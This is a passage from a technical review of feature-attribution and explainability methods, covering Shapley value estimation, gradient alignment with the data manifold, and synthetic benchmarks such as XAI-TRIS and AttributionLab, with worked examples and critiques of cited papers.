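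| KernelSHAP | Random features disappear, with most weight on removing very few or nearly all | Outputs |

With four features, for example, KernelSHAP gives a weight of 0.25 to each set of one or three known features and 0.125 to each set of two. These weights make the coefficients equal the Shapley values.

Han and colleagues also proved that no method fits best everywhere. If the network is not linear, a linear model that fits it closely under one kind of noise will fit it badly under another. Take the function f(t) = 4t − 3t², explained at t = 1. The gradient gives a line with slope −2, and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives a line with slope 1. At t = 0.9, the true value is 1.17, the gradient's line gives 1.2, and the Integrated Gradients line gives 0.9. At t = 0, the Integrated Gradients line gives the true value of 0, while the gradient's line gives 3.

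A user should therefore choose the method whose noise resembles the changes they care about. But the theorem does not require the noise to resemble the data, so a user who wants to understand the model on real cases has to add that requirement and check that the noise meets it.

### Checks for dependence and unrealistic inputs

A table of correlations can miss strong dependence between features. In Kumar and colleagues' example, the third feature is the product of two independent standard normal features, yet its correlation with each of them is zero. It is safer to train a flexible model to predict each feature from all the others. If none of these models predicts much better than guessing the feature's average, the two value functions will probably give similar scores.

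A more direct check is to compute both kinds of score and subtract one from the other. In the first example, the differences are −0.45 and 0.45, so all of x₂'s conditional score comes from its correlation with x₁. If the two kinds of score agree and the conditional estimates are good, dependence between features has little effect on the output being explained. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) presents a decomposition that combines both kinds of score in one explanation.

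Users can also test whether the altered inputs look real.

1. Save the inputs that LIME or KernelSHAP generates and mix them with an equal number of real examples that the method hasn't used.
2. Train a classifier to tell the two groups apart.
3. Measure its accuracy on new examples. An accuracy near 50% means that it found no difference.

The classifier has to be flexible, because a plain linear one would miss the difference if the method draws each column separately from the data. Every column then looks normal by itself, and only the combinations are wrong. High accuracy shows that the inputs are unrealistic, but not that the scores are misleading, since a model may still behave sensibly on such inputs, as g does and h does not. High accuracy also shows that an attack like Slack and colleagues' is possible, because that attack needs a way to recognise artificial inputs.

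Shapley values also have no threshold above which a feature counts as important, a weakness that statistical tests can address. *SHAP-XRT* (Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient whose age, blood pressure, weight and height get scores of 0.30, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.20. Reporting only weight, which has the highest score, might leave out another feature that matters, but reporting all four would not tell the doctor which ones matter.

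The test by Teneggi and colleagues takes one prediction, one feature and a set C of other features that are known. It draws the unknown features from their conditional distribution many times, both when the chosen feature is known and when it is not, and compares the model's outputs. The null hypothesis is that the two distributions of outputs are the same. For binary classification, they proved that each difference in the Shapley formula puts upper and lower bounds on the expected p-value of the matching test.

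The result depends on C. For the suppressor x₂, the null hypothesis is true if C is empty, because learning that x₂ = 2 leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged, but false if C contains x₁, because x₂ then determines the output exactly. Running both tests would identify x₂ as a suppressor, which its single score of −0.375 does not do. The test requires the conditional distribution of the features, so it is only as reliable as the estimate of that distribution.

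### Attributions from real data points only

Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, propose a definition that rules out artificial inputs, under which an attribution is valid only if the method builds it from unmodified data. LIME and the usual versions of SHAP fail this condition. Variants of LIME that fit the surrogate to real neighbours meet it, but those neighbours may not determine the surrogate's coefficients. In the data for g and h, for example, the only real points are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and any two coefficients that add up to 1 fit them perfectly.

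Li and Ting's own method, DFAX, does not use a surrogate. It groups the dataset by the model's predicted class. For each feature, it estimates how common the input's value is in the class predicted for that input and subtracts how common the value is in all the other classes.

Suppose the class is the sign of the output. In the suppressor example, x₂ has the same distribution in both classes, so DFAX gives it a score of zero, which neither kind of Shapley value does. But for the model f = x₁ at (1, 1), exact densities would give x₁ a score of about 0.48 and x₂ a score of about 0.47, even though the model ignores x₂. DFAX also scores each feature separately, so it would miss the two coin flips whose product determines the target.

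DFAX came first or second on nine of ten datasets in Li and Ting's comparison with five other methods. They removed features in order of importance and measured the classifier's average confidence, where lower is better. DFAX scored 0.32, the best existing method 0.46 and a random order 0.57. When they restored features instead, SHAP did worse than a random order. However, they removed features by replacing them with random numbers, which creates the kind of input their definition excludes. They reply that the definition applies to building an explanation and not to testing it. That is consistent, but a method can then score well by predicting how the classifier behaves on unrealistic inputs, which they say is rarely the goal.

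### Software for conditional scores

Most Shapley software computes only marginal scores. The main exception is shapr, an R package with a Python version called shaprpy. It offers about ten ways to estimate the conditional value function. Some draw the unknown features from a fitted distribution, such as a multivariate normal. Others train a regression model to predict the network's output from the known features alone. The computation grows quickly because each added feature doubles the number of feature sets, from 128 with 7 features to 16,384 with 14.

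The true conditional scores are unknown for real data, so shapr reports an indirect measure, MSE_v, which is the average squared difference between the model's output f(x) and the estimate of v(S) over many inputs and sets S. The exact conditional value has the lowest possible MSE_v, but it is not zero. In the first example it is 0.095, compared with 0.5 for the marginal estimate. Jullum and colleagues therefore use MSE_v to rank estimates, not to judge whether the best one is good enough. Errors in v(S) can also cancel out in the Shapley formula, although in simulations a low MSE_v usually went with accurate scores.

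Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, compared existing estimates with a new one based on TabPFN, a network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. TabPFN can predict from any set of columns without new training. The errors are in different units for each dataset, so they can only be compared within a row.

| Dataset | Average correlation | Assuming independence | Best TabPFN version | Best of all |
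|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, 7 features | 0.89 | 8.679 | 1.135 | 1.135 |
| Diabetes, 10 features | 0.35 | 0.196 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Wine, 11 features | 0.20 | 0.145 | 0.129 | 0.071 |

The best result on the wine data came from regression with random forests.

Assuming independence hurt accuracy most on the abalone data, where the features are measurements of the same shellfish and almost all rise together. But average correlation is only a rough guide, since the error was twice the lowest available on the wine data and 1.6 times the lowest on the diabetes data. These figures show how badly the independence assumption estimates conditional scores, but they aren't a reason to avoid marginal scores when the goal is to learn what the model computes.

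On a version of the abalone data with one more feature, TabPFN's error was 3.3% lower than that of the best earlier method, and it ran in 4 minutes instead of about 12 hours, although on faster hardware. Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN as only marginally worse than the best method where it is not the best itself, but on the wine data most TabPFN versions were hardly better than assuming independence. The wine model was a random forest, whose output changes in jumps, and TabPFN is better at smooth functions.

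In *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) recommend fitting the distribution of the features if it is roughly known. Otherwise, they recommend a flexible generative model, or a regression model of the same form as the model to be explained. Because the ranking of methods changes from one dataset to another, Jullum and colleagues advise users to run several estimates on their own data and compare the MSE_v scores.

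## Gradients and the directions in which the data vary

LIME and KernelSHAP can produce unrealistic inputs because they alter features separately. The gradient describes only tiny changes, but these can be unrealistic too. For a picture of a handwritten 3, the output might rise fastest when hundreds of scattered pixels become slightly lighter or darker, a change that never happens in real handwriting.

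A greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels is a point in a space with 1,024 dimensions, and almost every point in that space looks like static. According to the data-manifold hypothesis, realistic images lie on or near a curved surface (a manifold) with far fewer dimensions. Slightly tilting a 3 or thickening its stroke changes many pixels together and keeps the image on this surface, while brightening a single background pixel moves the image off it. The directions along the surface at a given image make up its tangent space.

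### Measuring alignment

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, proposed that an attribution has to lie close to the tangent space to be a meaningful explanation. They treat the attribution E as an arrow in pixel space, split it into a part inside the tangent space and a part at right angles to it, and compare lengths:

fraction in tangent space = ‖part of E in the tangent space‖ / ‖E‖.

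Suppose two features are always equal, so every real input has the form (t, t) and the tangent direction is (1, 1). The three models below all return t on every real input.

| Model | Gradient | Fraction in tangent space |
|---|---|---|
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| x₁ | (1, 0) | 0.71 |
| 3x₁ − 2x₂ | (3, −2) | 0.20 |

Accuracy tests on real inputs cannot distinguish these models, because their outputs differ only when the two features are unequal.

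Even a random vector lies partly in the tangent space. On average, its squared length is spread evenly over all d dimensions, so a k-dimensional tangent space contains about k/d of the squared length, or √(k/d) of the length. For 10 directions in 1,024 pixels, this chance level is about 0.1. A fraction of 0.31 is well above chance but still low, since the part of the vector outside the tangent space is about three times as long as the part inside.

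### Obtaining the surface from an autoencoder

Nobody has a formula for the surface of realistic images, so Bordt and colleagues used autoencoders. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called the code, and then reconstructs the image from it. A small change to one number in the code slightly changes the reconstruction. The direction of that change is a tangent direction, so a code of k numbers gives k tangent directions.

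For the 32-by-32 digits, they drew random codes of 10 numbers, decoded them into new images and had another network label them. These images lie exactly on a known surface. Photographs and medical images need longer codes, so they passed existing ones through an autoencoder and kept the reconstructions with their original labels. In both cases they trained the classifier on the autoencoder's output, so the surface matched the data the classifier had seen. The most realistic generators of the time were unsuitable because their codes were almost as long as the images, and if k equals d, every attribution has a fraction of 1.

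### Results on six datasets

Bordt and colleagues compared the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad on digits in two sizes, a mix of handwritten letters and digits, small colour photographs (CIFAR10), chest X-rays and retinal photographs. They report that every method's average fraction was above chance on every dataset and that the plain gradient was generally the least aligned.

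The best method depended on the dataset. Gradient times input did best on the small digits and CIFAR10, and SmoothGrad did best on the letters and both medical datasets. The researchers repeated the small-digit experiment ten times with new autoencoders and classifiers, and the methods ranked in the same order nine times, so the ranking was not an accident of one training run. Image size seems to matter, because SmoothGrad improved on the gradient for the small digits only after the researchers enlarged the same images to 256 by 256 pixels.

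A map can also become more aligned for reasons unrelated to the model. If the background pixels of a digit image are zero, gradient times input is zero there, whatever the gradient is, so the map takes on the shape of the digit.

The X-ray result needs another check because the stated dimensions, 7,168 code numbers for 57,344 pixels, give a chance level of 0.35, not the 0.20 that Bordt and colleagues used. The fractions they plot for X-rays lie between about 0.15 and 0.40, so if the dimensions are right, many of these attributions were no better aligned with the tangent space than random directions. Projecting random directions into the estimated tangent space would measure the chance level directly.

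### What the user study measured

Thirty students, most of them with no experience of machine learning, compared pairs of maps. They could also answer that the two were similar.

- Asked which part of a digit's attribution was more structured, they chose the part inside the tangent space in 580 of 600 decisions and never chose the part outside it.
- Given two attributions for the same digit, they chose the one with the larger fraction 315 times and the other 143 times. The average fractions were 0.38 and 0.32.
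- On CIFAR10, they judged that gradient times input highlighted the object better than the plain gradient, by 217 decisions to 36. The average fractions were 0.43 and 0.27.

The first result is almost inevitable, because the tangent space contains only changes that the decoder can generate. Even a random direction in it looks structured, as Bordt and colleagues point out. None of the questions were about what the classifier had used. In the shorter version of the paper, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2023) replaced the claim that aligned attributions are more "structured and explanatory" with the claim that they are more perceptually aligned, which means that they look meaningful to people. The study supports this narrower claim much better.

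### Why accurate networks can have unaligned gradients

Bordt and colleagues proved that training a network to be accurate does not guarantee that its gradients will be aligned. Their proof uses data that lie on a closed curve. In two dimensions, the curve is a square with slightly rounded corners at (−0.5, 0), (0.5, 0), (0.5, 1) and (−0.5, 1). The label is the sign of x₁, and there are no data close to x₁ = 0.

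The classifier that separates the two classes by the widest margin uses only x₁, so its gradient points along the first axis everywhere. This direction is tangent to the data on the horizontal sides of the square, where the fraction is 1, and perpendicular to the data on the vertical sides, where the fraction is 0. The classifier makes no errors, but its gradient is completely unaligned for about half of the data. The full proof extends the curve to any number of dimensions and covers two-layer networks of unlimited width.

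The same example counts against the criterion. On the right-hand side of the square, the attribution (1, 0) correctly identifies x₁ as the only feature that the classifier uses and the only one that determines the label. Its fraction is 0 because no small realistic change alters x₁ there. An attribution can therefore be faithful to the model and informative about the target, yet fail a requirement that Bordt and colleagues call necessary.

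Gradient alignment also does not always rise with accuracy. During training on the small digits, the fraction of the gradient along the directions in which the data vary started at chance, rose quickly and then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2025) measured the same fraction in face classifiers, using the autoencoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion. Two ordinary networks scored about 0.15 and 0.18, barely above chance, and the fraction stayed fairly steady across models with different accuracies. Training a network to have more aligned gradients raised its fraction from 0.175 to 0.406 but lowered its accuracy from 96.5% to 91.8%.

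### The density model hidden in a classifier

If a classifier can be accurate without aligned gradients, it is puzzling that its gradients have any visible structure. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) offers an explanation based on the logits, a classifier's scores for each class before the softmax turns them into probabilities.

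The predictions don't fully determine the gradient of a single logit, because adding the same function to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Suppose two classes have the logits x₁ and −x₁. If we add 5x₂ to both, the predictions stay the same, but the gradient of the first logit changes from (1, 0) to (1, 5). If the data vary only along x₁, the fraction of this gradient that lies in the tangent space drops from 1 to 0.20.

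Srinivas and Fleuret interpret this extra content as a model of the images themselves. We can read the exponential of the logit for "cat" as an unnormalized estimate of how common each image is among cat pictures. The logit's gradient shows which small changes would make the picture more typical of cats. They suggest that gradients look structured when this implicit density model resembles the real distribution of images.

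To test this, they trained networks on small photographs in 100 classes. One network had a penalty that brought the hidden density closer to the data (score matching), and another had a penalty that did the opposite. They then removed the pixels that each network's gradients ranked as least important and measured the network's accuracy. The score-matched network did better than the ordinary one, and the network with the opposite penalty did worst. However, score matching lowered accuracy on intact images from 78.0% to 72.2%.

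A second version of the test used the maps from all the networks to choose which pixels to remove from the ordinary network's input. The score-matched network's gradients identified the pixels unimportant to the ordinary network better than the ordinary network's own gradients did. This suggests that doing well on the test depends mostly on information about the images, which any good density model could supply.

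Bordt and colleagues related the density account to the tangent space. If the data fill a thin band around the surface evenly, the density doesn't change as we move straight off the surface, so a model gradient that matches the density's gradient must be tangent to the surface. If the density falls off with distance, moving a slightly off-surface image straight back makes it more typical, and this direction can dominate the gradient. The fall-off is the same for every class, so dividing each class's density by the overall density removes it. In practice, a user can explain the difference between two logits instead of a single logit, which also cancels any function added to both.

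### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training alters each training image, within a set limit, to increase the network's error as much as possible, and then trains the network on the altered image. On the small digits, Bordt and colleagues found that this raised the gradient's average fraction from 0.31 to 0.68. Gradient times input, applied to the ordinary network, reached only 0.40. Adversarial training also raised the gradient's fraction on CIFAR10 and both medical datasets.

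Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) showed in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that, for very small random noise, alignment is the same property as robustness to changes that leave the surface. For example, noise changes the output of the model 3x₁ − 2x₂ by an average squared amount proportional to 3² + 2² = 13, of which 12.5 comes from noise at right angles to the data. The off-surface share is 96%, which equals 1 minus the square of the fraction of the gradient's length that lies along the data.

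Robust training treats directions along the surface and off it alike, but to classify inputs, a network has to respond to some changes along the surface, because these turn one class into another. It can stop responding to changes off the surface without losing accuracy on real inputs. A penalty on the size of the gradient has the same effect. For example, to fit data of the form (t, t), the two weights only have to add up to 1, and the smallest such weights are (0.5, 0.5), which are perfectly aligned with the data. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof of this for real networks.

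The paper's measurements on CIFAR10 fit the argument. As the robustness penalty increased, the networks first became less sensitive to off-surface noise, while their sensitivity along the surface hardly changed. With still stronger penalties, sensitivity along the surface also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply. At intermediate penalty strengths, the gradients most resembled those of a separate image generator, so more robustness does not always mean better gradients.

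Srinivas and colleagues also distinguish the data manifold from a signal manifold, which includes only the parts of the image that carry information about the label. The distinction matters because the data manifold's tangent space includes every realistic change, whether or not it is relevant to the label. In the two-feature example with the distractor, the data fill the whole plane, so every attribution has a fraction of 1, including the misleading weights (1, −1).

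They state that the gradients of the best possible classifier lie on the signal manifold, and they define a distractor as a part of the input that is independent of the label. The suppressor variable is a counterexample because it meets this definition, yet the best classifier uses it to cancel noise. The result needs the stronger condition that the distractor remains uninformative once the signal is known.

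### Aligning the map or aligning the model

Adversarial training changes the network so that it responds less to unrealistic changes, which makes its gradients more aligned. Projecting the gradient into the tangent space changes only the map, so it can hide differences in how models respond to such changes. For example, the model 3x₁ − 2x₂ has gradient (3, −2), which projects to (0.5, 0.5), the same map as for the perfectly aligned model. But if a fault raises the second feature by 1, the first model's output falls by 2, while the aligned model's output rises by 0.5.

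Simpson, Costanza and colleagues (2025), in *Tangentially Aligned Integrated Gradients for User-Friendly Explanations*, take the second route. For each image, they search for the Integrated Gradients baseline that gives the most aligned map. In three examples, the alignment score rose above 0.9, compared with at most 0.25 for the usual baselines. They did not test whether the maps were faithful to the network.

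There is good reason to doubt it, because in a linear model the score of feature i is its weight times (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), where x′ is the baseline. If no weight is zero and any baseline is allowed, some baseline will therefore produce any given map. Their finding that ordinary baselines do worse than chance on CIFAR10 is also unreliable, because they compared a squared fraction with the unsquared chance level of about 0.2. The squared level is about 0.05.

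Bordt and colleagues never proposed alignment as a sufficient test. A random vector from the tangent space has an alignment of 1 without using the classifier, so it would fail the test that randomises a network's parameters. They ranked the pixels of the small digits by the tangent space alone, and this ranking beat all four attribution methods in a benchmark that removes the top-ranked pixels and retrains the network. The ranking would fail on images with an extra object unrelated to the label, as in the BlockMNIST dataset. The researchers still maintain that a map without any meaningful relationship to the data is not an explanation, even if the model responds strongly to what the map shows. That is reasonable if the map is meant to show a person which realistic features matter, but not if it is meant to reveal how the model can go wrong.

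The fraction also depends on the autoencoder. A network trained on real photographs may rely on fine texture that the autoencoder blurs away, and a real feature would then be counted as unrealistic. *GeoEdit* (2026), a method for editing pictures, estimates tangent directions without a short code. It makes many small changes to the random noise from which a generator produces an image, and finds the main directions in which the results differ. The user still has to choose how many directions to keep, and the chance level changes with that number. A sensible check is to repeat the measurement with several code lengths or generators, comparing the attribution with random directions each time. If the gradient of a logit difference stays near chance throughout, this is better treated as evidence about the model's sensitivity to unrealistic changes than as a reason to switch to a better-looking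 map.

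## Synthetic images with known important pixels

Researchers can only estimate which changes to a photograph are realistic, but if they generate the images themselves, they know exactly which pixels carry the label. They can then compare an attribution with those pixels. XAI-TRIS, the benchmark on which PatternNet had mixed results, also includes suppressor variables.

### How XAI-TRIS builds its images

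Clark and colleagues combine a background of 64 by 64 pixels with a T or L shape made of four square blocks. In most versions, each image is α times the shape plus (1 − α) times the background, so a small α makes the shape faint. The label depends on the shapes in one of four ways.

- In the linear version, a T near the top left means one class, and an L near the bottom right means the other.
- The multiplicative version has the same shapes in the same places, but they rescale the background instead of adding to it.
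- In the XOR version, both shapes appear in every image, each either added to the background or subtracted from it. The class depends on whether the two signs match.
- In the moved-or-rotated version, one smaller shape appears in a random place and orientation.

The white-noise background has independent pixels. A second background blurs this noise over a radius of about 10 pixels, so neighbouring pixels are nearly equal. (A third uses ImageNet photographs.)

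Blurring the noise creates suppressors. A pixel just inside the shape contains signal plus background, and a pixel just outside contains almost the same background but no signal. Subtracting the outside pixel from the inside one recovers the signal, so a good network uses both. This explanation fits the accuracies of a linear model, which reached 100.0% on blurred noise with α = 0.02 but only 89.7% on white noise, even though the shapes were stronger there (α = 0.03).

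The answer key contains the pixels of the shapes. In the linear and multiplicative versions, it includes both positions where a shape can appear, because an empty corner is as informative as a filled one. In the XOR version, no single pixel is related to the label, just as neither of the two coin flips is related to the target on its own. The shapes are in the key for that version only because of how the researchers constructed the images.

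### Scoring a map of four pixels

Importance mass error is the share of the total absolute score that falls outside the key:

IME = 1 − Σ_key |sᵢ| / Σ_all |sᵢ|.

For example, if the first two of four pixels in a row are in the key and the attribution is (0.5, 0.1, −0.3, 0.1), the absolute scores add up to 1. The pixels in the key account for 0.6 of that, so the error is 0.4.

Earth mover's distance also accounts for how far away the misplaced scores are. It treats the absolute scores as a pile of earth and finds the least work needed to move it into the shape of the key, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), where work is the amount moved times the distance. We move 0.3 from the third pixel to the second, a distance of 1, and 0.1 from the fourth to the second, a distance of 2. The total work is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Dividing by 3, the largest possible distance, gives 0.17.

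The attribution (1, 0, 0, 0) has the same earth mover's distance, because half of its earth has to move one pixel, but its importance mass error is 0. Clark and colleagues added the second measure for this reason. A network may use only some of the pixels in the key, and a method shouldn't lose marks for leaving out the others. (They report both measures subtracted from 1, so that higher is better.)

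A uniform map gives the chance level for importance mass error. The two fixed shapes cover about an eighth of the image, so chance level is nearly 0.88. The moving shape covers much less, so chance level is closer to 1.

### Methods that did worse than an edge filter

Clark and colleagues compared 16 attribution methods with simple image filters that ignore the network. On blurred backgrounds, a Laplace filter, which detects edges, beat nearly all the methods in the moved-or-rotated and XOR versions. It performed best of all for fully connected networks in the moved-or-rotated version.

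The filter compares each pixel with its neighbours. In one dimension, it adds the values on either side and subtracts twice the value in the middle. For a row of pixels with values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, the result is 0 at every inner pixel. If a shape adds 2 to the third and fourth pixels, the row becomes 1, 2, 5, 6, 5, 6, and the filter returns 2, −2, −2, 2. It therefore removes a smooth background and keeps the outline of a sharp-edged shape. It doesn't remove a white-noise background, because white noise changes sharply from pixel to pixel.

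The moving shapes were also unusually visible. On blurred noise, the researchers had to raise α to 0.375 before the networks were accurate enough, compared with 0.02 for the fixed shapes, so they advise caution about this version. The filter is not an explanation, but its success means that a method can score well here by outlining whatever stands out.

Background correlation lowered most explanation methods' scores. In later whitening experiments on 8-by-8-pixel images, Clark and colleagues found that three of five ways of decorrelating the pixels brought the average scores almost back to the white-noise level, though the gains varied widely between methods. The researchers trained new networks on the transformed images, so some of the improvement may come from networks that rely less on the background.

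### PatternLocal on three features

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* introduces PatternLocal, a three-step method that turns a local surrogate's weights into a pattern.

1. It fits a linear surrogate to the network around the input, for example with LIME, and takes the weights w.
2. It computes the surrogate's output ỹ = w · x for real training examples, giving more weight to those close to the input.
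3. It regresses each feature on ỹ. The slopes are the scores.

Without regularisation, the result is a = Cov(x, ỹ)/Var(ỹ), where both terms use the weighted examples. This is the Haufe correction applied to a neighbourhood. Because the regression uses the surrogate's output and not the true label, the scores still depend on the network.

The paper's example has three features, x = (s₁ + d, s₂ − d, d), where s₁, s₂ and d are independent and normal. The label is the sign of s₁s₂, so x₃ is a suppressor. A model can recover the product exactly by computing (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), whose gradient is (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂). If s₁ = 2, s₂ = 1 and d = 1, the input is (3, 0, 1) and the gradient is (1, 2, 1), which gives the suppressor as much weight as x₁.

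If all three variables have variance 1, the covariance matrix Σ of the features has rows (2, −1, 1), (−1, 2, −1) and (1, −1, 1). Multiplying it by the gradient gives (1, 2, 0), so the suppressor's score is zero. This holds at every input because the suppressor's entry is always w₁ − w₂ + w₃, which is zero for this model.

### What a narrow neighbourhood does

The paper states that the cancellation holds for any local kernel (the function that sets the weights) that depends only on distance. But the calculation above uses the covariance of the whole dataset. So does the paper's appendix, which writes the covariance as kernel-weighted but then fills in the unweighted variances of s₁, s₂ and d.

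The weights change that covariance. Suppose the kernel is exp(−D²/2h²), where D is the distance from the input and h is the width. For normally distributed data, the weighted covariance matrix is

(Σ⁻¹ + I/h²)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. When h is small, the second term dominates and the matrix approaches h²I. Multiplying the surrogate's weights by this only rescales them, so the suppressor returns. A small round neighbourhood contains too little of the data's overall shape to reveal that the features are correlated.

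The table gives the scores for the example, rescaled so that x₁ always gets 1.

| Kernel width h | x₁ | x₂ | Suppressor x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.68 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.57 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.68 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.97 | 0.96 |
| Surrogate's own weights | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The claim is therefore false for narrow kernels. In the paper's simulation with 2,500 points, the suppressor's average score was almost zero, which is what a wide kernel would produce. A possible remedy is to measure the kernel's distances relative to the spread of the data, using Σ⁻¹. If the data are normally distributed, the weighted covariance is then a multiple of Σ, and the suppressor cancels at any kernel width.

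With the ordinary kernel, the neighbourhood must be wide enough to show the correlations but narrow enough to describe the network near the input. The researchers chose the width that minimised the earth mover's distance to the answer key on validation images, but real data has no answer key. The tuning also favoured PatternLocal in the comparison, because it had four adjustable settings while the plain gradient and the edge filters had none.

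### PatternLocal on shapes and brain scans

With fully connected networks on XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal did much better than the other methods in the XOR version and on moving shapes over white noise. On moving shapes over blurred noise, it still beat the other attribution methods, but the edge filters matched or beat it. When the researchers gradually replaced white noise with blurred noise in the XOR images, PatternLocal's scores stayed stable while the other methods got worse. This is the clearest evidence that PatternLocal handles suppressors.

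The shapes in the second benchmark have less obvious edges. For *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*, Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024) added three to five artificial lesions to each slice of brain scans from about 1,000 healthy adults. The network has to tell round lesions from irregular ones. Roundness is 4π times the lesion's area divided by the square of its perimeter, which gives 1 for a circle and 0.79 for a square. Round lesions score above 0.8 and irregular ones below 0.4. The lesion pixels are the ones known to be important, and the surrounding brain tissue can act as a suppressor.

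The training set had only 2,500 scans for 16,384 pixels, so PatternLocal and LIME scored patches of similar pixels. The table compares complete maps with maps that keep only scores above 0.9. Lower numbers in the table are better.

| Method | Distance, full map | Distance, top scores | Mass error, full map | Mass error, top scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 0.969 | 0.827 |
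| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 0.971 | 0.976 |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 0.185 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Sobel filter | 0.137 | 0.276 | 0.950 | 1.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 0.894 | 0.538 |

On full maps, PatternLocal did worse than both edge filters, even though the lesions have soft outlines. It had the lowest earth mover's distance only after the researchers discarded the lower scores, and even then 83% of its remaining score fell outside the lesions. Some of this is unavoidable because the patches don't follow the lesions' outlines. Integrated Gradients had a lower mass error, although its results varied widely between scans. The researchers argue that people look mainly at the strongest patches, which is a fair reason to report the comparison without the lower scores. But the results don't support their conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on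 both benchmarks.

PatternLocal also needs training images that line up, because its patterns, like PatternNet's, are averages over many images. Brain scans in a standard view nearly line up, but in holiday photographs the same pixel may show a face in one and the sky in another.

### An answer key for the data or for the network

All the lesions in a scan are of the same type, so a network could classify the scan from one lesion and ignore the others. Oliveira and colleagues found that heatmaps generally missed some of the lesions. Knowing where the lesions are isn't enough to tell whether the method failed to highlight lesions the network used or the network never used them.

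Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish a ground truth for the data from a ground truth for the trained model, much as Chen and colleagues did for attributions. XAI-TRIS provides a ground truth for the data. The ground truth for the model can differ because the network uses too few of the shape's pixels, which importance mass error does not penalise, or because it uses background pixels to cancel noise, which both measures penalise. Clark and colleagues penalise importance assigned to the background deliberately, in line with the statistical association property, but a map that describes the network correctly may therefore score low on images with blurred noise.

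This also complicates comparisons between networks. A fully connected network and a convolutional one reached 99.5% and 100.0% accuracy on moving shapes over blurred noise, yet the same attribution methods scored much better on the convolutional network. The methods may work better on that architecture, or the two networks may use different pixels.

Newer benchmarks still assume that a model uses only the pixels that predict the class. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books, and counts highlighting the backgrounds as an error because they don't predict the class. But a model can also use suppressors, which are pixels that don't predict the class on their own but help cancel noise in the pixels that do. Highlighting those isn't necessarily an error.

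One way to build an answer key for what a trained network relies on is to experiment on the network itself. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues remove one part of a synthetic input, such as a bird's wings, and record how much the output falls. Because they generate the input, they can remove the part without leaving a hole. However, removing one part at a time can miss parts the network uses. If either the beak or the wings is enough for the network to recognise a bird, removing just one doesn't change the output, so both score zero. Using these scores as the answer key also favours attribution methods that compute the same difference.

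Another way to know which pixels matter is to limit what the network can use. Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, arrange four photographs in a grid and cut a trained network's connections so that each photograph has its own classifier. The other three photographs can't affect that classifier's output, so any importance score they receive is wrong. To catch methods that merely highlight familiar objects, they put photographs of the same class in two opposite corners. The test can't show which pixels matter within the photograph the classifier uses.

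### Networks with weights set by hand

*AttributionLab* avoids training altogether, and illustrates the reason with a network trained on two images, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge. The network classified both images correctly. When the researchers showed it each object separately, it still classified both edge objects correctly but only one of the two central ones. It had apparently learned to ignore half of what it was meant to use. This example shows that the problem can occur, but not how often it occurs with 40,000 training images.

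The designed network instead counts pixels of certain colours and reports which colour is most common. It detects whole numbers with rectifiers. For example, the expression

ReLU(ReLU(x − 4) − ReLU(x − 5))

returns 1 for any whole number above 4 and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the corresponding expression for "above 5" gives a detector for exactly 5. Three such detectors check a pixel's red, green and blue values. The network adds their results and subtracts 2, so only a pixel that matches on all three gets a 1. Later layers add up the matches for each colour. The finished network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, about half as many as a small standard image classifier.

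Every coloured foreground pixel counts equally, and a final softmax makes pixels of one colour count against the other colours, so the key includes signs. The researchers scored attributions with F1, which combines the share of the attribution that lies in the key with the share of the key that the attribution covers. A method failed if its F1 was below 0.5.

- DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values, found the relevant pixels but often got their signs wrong.
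- LIME passed or failed depending on the software that divided the image into patches.
- Integrated Gradients and occlusion passed when the baseline was the actual background colour, (20, 20, 20), and failed when it was black. The two colours are hard to tell apart by eye.
- Grad-CAM passed, but only for pixels that raise the output and against a blurred key.

The researchers then made the network respond unpredictably to colours it was not designed to handle, as a trained network might. This let them check evaluations that restore or delete pixels in order of their attribution scores. They ranked the attribution methods by each evaluation and by how well the methods identified the pixels known to be important. The correlation between the two rankings fell from 0.42 to 0.02 for the evaluation that restores pixels, and from 0.61 to 0.47 for the one that deletes them.

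As with other artificial tests, passing this one doesn't prove that an explanation method is reliable, and a simple colour-counting network is unlike most trained networks. *WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, 2026) uses more realistic data but still sets the weights by hand. It introduces 14 networks that pass information between neighbouring atoms, each designed to detect one chemical group in real molecules. The networks made no errors on millions of examples.

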